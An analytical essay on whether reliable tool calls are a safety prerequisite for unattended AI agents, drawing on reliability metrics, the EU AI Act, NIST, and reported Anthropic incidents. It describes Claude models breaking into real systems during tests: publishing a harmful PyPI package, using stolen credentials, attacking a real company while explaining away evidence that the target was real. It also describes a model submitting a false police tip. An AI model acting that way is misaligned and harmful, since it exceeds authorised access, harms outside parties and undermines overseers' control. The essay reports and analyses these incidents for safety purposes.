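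The refund agent fails in the same way when it makes a valid call to pay a customer who has already complained to the bank. Better formatting would not help, because no component has malfunctioned.

Engineers also separate dangerous failures from harmless ones. Rabanser and colleagues explain that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, sets its targets for the probability of dangerous failures. A rejected refund call is usually harmless because the money stays where it was. If the agent's job were to freeze stolen cards, a rejected call would let a thief keep spending.

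In alignment research, an agent is unsafe if it pursues aims that its users or other people would object to, and perfect formatting only makes it better at pursuing them. Rabanser and colleagues do not measure whether agents have such aims. They use "safety" more narrowly, to mean that an agent does only limited harm when it fails at a legitimate task.

### The case for counting it

The argument that reliable tool calls are a safety matter has three premises:

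1. When nobody reviews an agent's actions, its errors take effect.
2. Policy checks and audit logs depend on calls that software can read.
3. Tests of an agent that behaves erratically are a poor guide to its next run.

If all three are true, an operator needs reliable tool calls before leaving an agent unattended.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that unreviewed errors take effect. They give the example of coding assistants, which became popular despite imperfect reliability because a programmer approves their output first. Their argument applies to format errors that software alters or loses, but not to those it rejects, since a harness can stop a rejected call from running. Repair code can turn "$40.00" into 40 cents, and NVIDIA's server cut off part of a database command. Other malformed calls disappear, which matters if the missing action would have prevented harm.

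Checks and logs depend partly on readable tool calls. If a gate can't extract the amount of a refund, it can't compare it with the original charge. The gate can still fail closed and block the call, so the refund does no damage. Even then, if the parser discards the call without logging it, an investigator will find no sign that the agent tried to pay the customer.

Finding past incidents depends on readable logs. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. The company had found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, but that search missed some transcripts with internet access. A later search of about 481 million transcripts looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. It passed 9.2 million to Claude for review and found the same four incidents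 and no others as severe. Such a search works only if the logs preserve the addresses in a recognisable form. Someone also has to run it, and Anthropic did not find the fourth incident, which happened in January, until August.

The premise about erratic behaviour is the best supported of the three. In one of the four incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack once it identified its target as real. When Anthropic restarted the run from earlier points, the model continued the attack in most of the reruns. An evaluator who had seen only the original run might have concluded that the model reliably stops.

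The usual answer to erratic behaviour is to run more tests. Anthropic recreated one of the incidents in a simulation, where Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time. If runs are independent, a model with a 30% failure rate has a 34% chance of passing three tests in a row, but only a 3% chance of passing ten. Testing is therefore still useful when behaviour is erratic, but it takes more runs.

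However, this premise is about run-to-run consistency, which an agent can lack even if all its calls are well formed. The argument as a whole supports readable calls, complete logs and repeated tests. It doesn't show that an agent with lower format reliability is less safe if its harness detects every malformed call.

### Well-formed calls that did harm

The four incidents are a useful test because Anthropic attributes none of them to malformed calls. Each began with a cybersecurity exercise in which Claude had to find hidden information on a fictional target. Claude was told there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The seven runs involved lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

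In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful software package to PyPI, the main public source of Python code. It needed an email address to open an account, so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, failed, and found a disposable email service instead. It then published three versions of the package, which fifteen systems installed, and used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. This took a long series of working tool calls. A model that garbled more of its calls might have given up, though it could also have retried them and taken longer.

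Anthropic identified two underlying problems. The model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and it was willing to risk harm to finish its task. It repeatedly stated that the internet was simulated, despite clear evidence that it was real. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make this evidence clearer, the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. A better schema or parser would not fix either problem.

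An agent can behave consistently from run to run and still do something unsafe. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target of the same name and attacked the company in all four of its runs. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so its behaviour did respond to relevant information.

However, a call that stops the run or asks for help is a safeguard for an unattended agent, so losing it can be dangerous even if losing a refund call would not be. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

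Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Running its existing tests more times would not have covered this case. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate the incidents separately.

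The false police tip of July 2026 involved a much more ordinary action, submitting a web form. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and wrote in the form that it might have information about a case. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

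A format check could not have caught the false tip, because a text field accepts false statements as well as true ones. The tip barely counts as a silent failure, even if the term is defined broadly as a step that did not do what the person asked. The model was instructed to perform tasks on real pages, so part of the fault lies in the assignment. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended action, and describes the real-world impact of the cases found so far as minimal.

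Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that the company discovered the tip only after more than two months. If so, most of the delay passed before the company knew about the tip. The police later found the submission in the site's records, so the evidence had been there, but nothing had prompted anyone to look for it.

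### A malformed call that harms nobody

In the reverse case, the refund agent writes every amount one night in the form "$40.00", and the harness rejects every call. The agent's format reliability for refunds is zero, but it makes no wrong payments. The shop can pay its customers the next morning if an alarm reports the missing refunds.

This agent satisfies the formal rule that no malformed call runs, but it fails the liveness requirement that customers eventually get their money. An engineer would probably call the night safe but unsuccessful. The formatting is not evidence that the agent was misaligned, since it was trying to do what the shop wanted.

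These cases show that format reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety in general. Whether a particular job requires it depends on what happens if the agent does nothing. An aircraft in flight has to keep working, but the refund agent can stop when its tool calls fail, as a train can when its signalling fails.

### Rabanser and colleagues on safety and reliability

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1% would still get a high score. The formula for safety is:

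```
safety = 1 - (share of tasks with a violation
              × average severity of those violations)
```

A language model rates the severity of each violation as 0.25 (low), 0.5 (medium) or 1 (high). This formula can hide rare disasters too. An agent that breaks a minor rule in 4% of tasks scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99. An agent that does the most serious kind of harm in 1% of tasks gets the same score, 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99, though the shop would much prefer the first agent. The researchers publish the frequency and severity separately, and they recommend treating any decline in safety as a hard constraint. An operator should therefore read those two figures instead of the combined score.

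On Princeton's dashboard, the agent with the second-highest reliability has a safety score of 0.97. It broke a rule in about 6% of tasks, and the average severity was about 0.53. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations among the agents tested, which is a concern for a shop that wants an agent to handle money.

The researchers argue that the more autonomy an agent has, the more reliable it should have to be. An agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant, but they consider it unacceptable if its output takes effect without review. They suggest that companies set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial to real work, much as aircraft must be certified before entering service.

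They regard reliability as necessary for safety but not sufficient. An agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals that its users don't share. They also warn that companies could optimise for reliability scores without fixing the underlying faults, or use good scores to justify releasing an agent too early.

They consider the objection that reliability needs no separate measurement, because a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. They accept this for a model that never makes mistakes, but current models are far from that. Two models with the same success rate can differ greatly if one always fails the same tasks and the other fails different tasks each time, as GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 did on Microsoft's benchmark. This reply is convincing and will remain so while agents fail a noticeable share of their tasks.

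Another objection is that consistency is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool should produce different ideas each time, and an agent that tries several approaches may cope better with obstacles. Rabanser and colleagues reply that developers can change the weight of a measure or leave it out. This flexibility makes their scores more useful but weakens any claim that every unattended agent must score well on the same fixed set of measures.

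Format reliability is also not among their twelve measures. A malformed call affects their scores only indirectly, for instance if the agent can't recover and fails the task. So their argument for reliable outcomes doesn't show that an operator needs a high rate of well-formed calls when the harness can correct or reject the bad ones.

Engineers classically define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given time under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues explain that this definition is hard to apply to agents because developers often haven't defined what counts as a failure, which requests the agent will receive, or the conditions in which it will work. A refund agent with four tools and written rules comes much closer to meeting these requirements than a general assistant with access to the web. The shop could define a failure as a wrong, missing or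 repeated refund and estimate its rate from past nights.

### What the law and standards require

The European Union's AI Act requires consistency only from high-risk systems. Under Article 15, these systems must achieve appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example through backups and fail-safe plans. Other articles require automatic logs, as well as human oversight that is proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context.

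The article does not mention tool calls or require identical behaviour in every run. A provider could reasonably argue that an agent performs consistently as a system if its harness catches malformed calls. The law's high-risk categories include certain uses in hiring, credit scoring and policing. An agent that only refunds duplicate payments probably falls outside them.

As adopted in 2024, the Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A company that builds a high-risk agent should therefore check which dates are in force.

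The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework defines reliability in nearly the classical way, as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. NIST treats being valid and reliable as a necessary condition for trustworthiness and as the base for its other characteristics, and it lists safety as one of those. Like Rabanser and colleagues, it therefore treats safety as distinct from reliability, though safety may depend on it.

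### Where "prerequisite" is too strong

The claim that an agent needs reliable tool calls before it can run unattended fits some jobs much better than others:

| Job | If the agent's call is lost or rejected | If a valid call is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the day's charges | The summary is incomplete | An employee may act on a wrong figure |
| Try out changes on a test copy | The run is wasted | The shop discards the copy |
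| Refund duplicate charges | The customer waits | The shop or the customer loses money |
| Freeze stolen cards | The thief keeps spending | An innocent customer can't pay |

For the test copy, unreliable calls mainly waste time and computing power. For stolen cards, reliable calls are a prerequisite unless another system can freeze the cards when the agent fails. In a related point about monitoring, Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the threshold for stepping in could depend on how critical the task is and whether its actions are reversible.

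An action is reversible in practice only if somebody discovers the mistake in time. Anthropic took months to find both the false tip and the January break-in. Some effects also remain after a reversal. In the Claude Opus 4.7 incident, the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. A backup might restore the records, but it can't undo the download.

Effective containment can replace much of the need for reliability. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. An operator can check the isolation before a run by trying to reach an outside address from inside the agent's environment. But internet access is sometimes deliberate. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case at the UK AI Security Institute, where evaluators had given Claude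 Mythos 5 internet access and it took unauthorised actions.

The refund agent needs access to the payment service, so the shop can't isolate the agent completely, but it can limit the damage. If the harness allowed at most ten refunds a night and no more than $40 each, the agent could pay out at most $400 a night, whatever the model wrote. Each kind of side effect needs its own limit, because within those limits the agent could still give the reason `fraudulent` ten times and block ten customers' cards.
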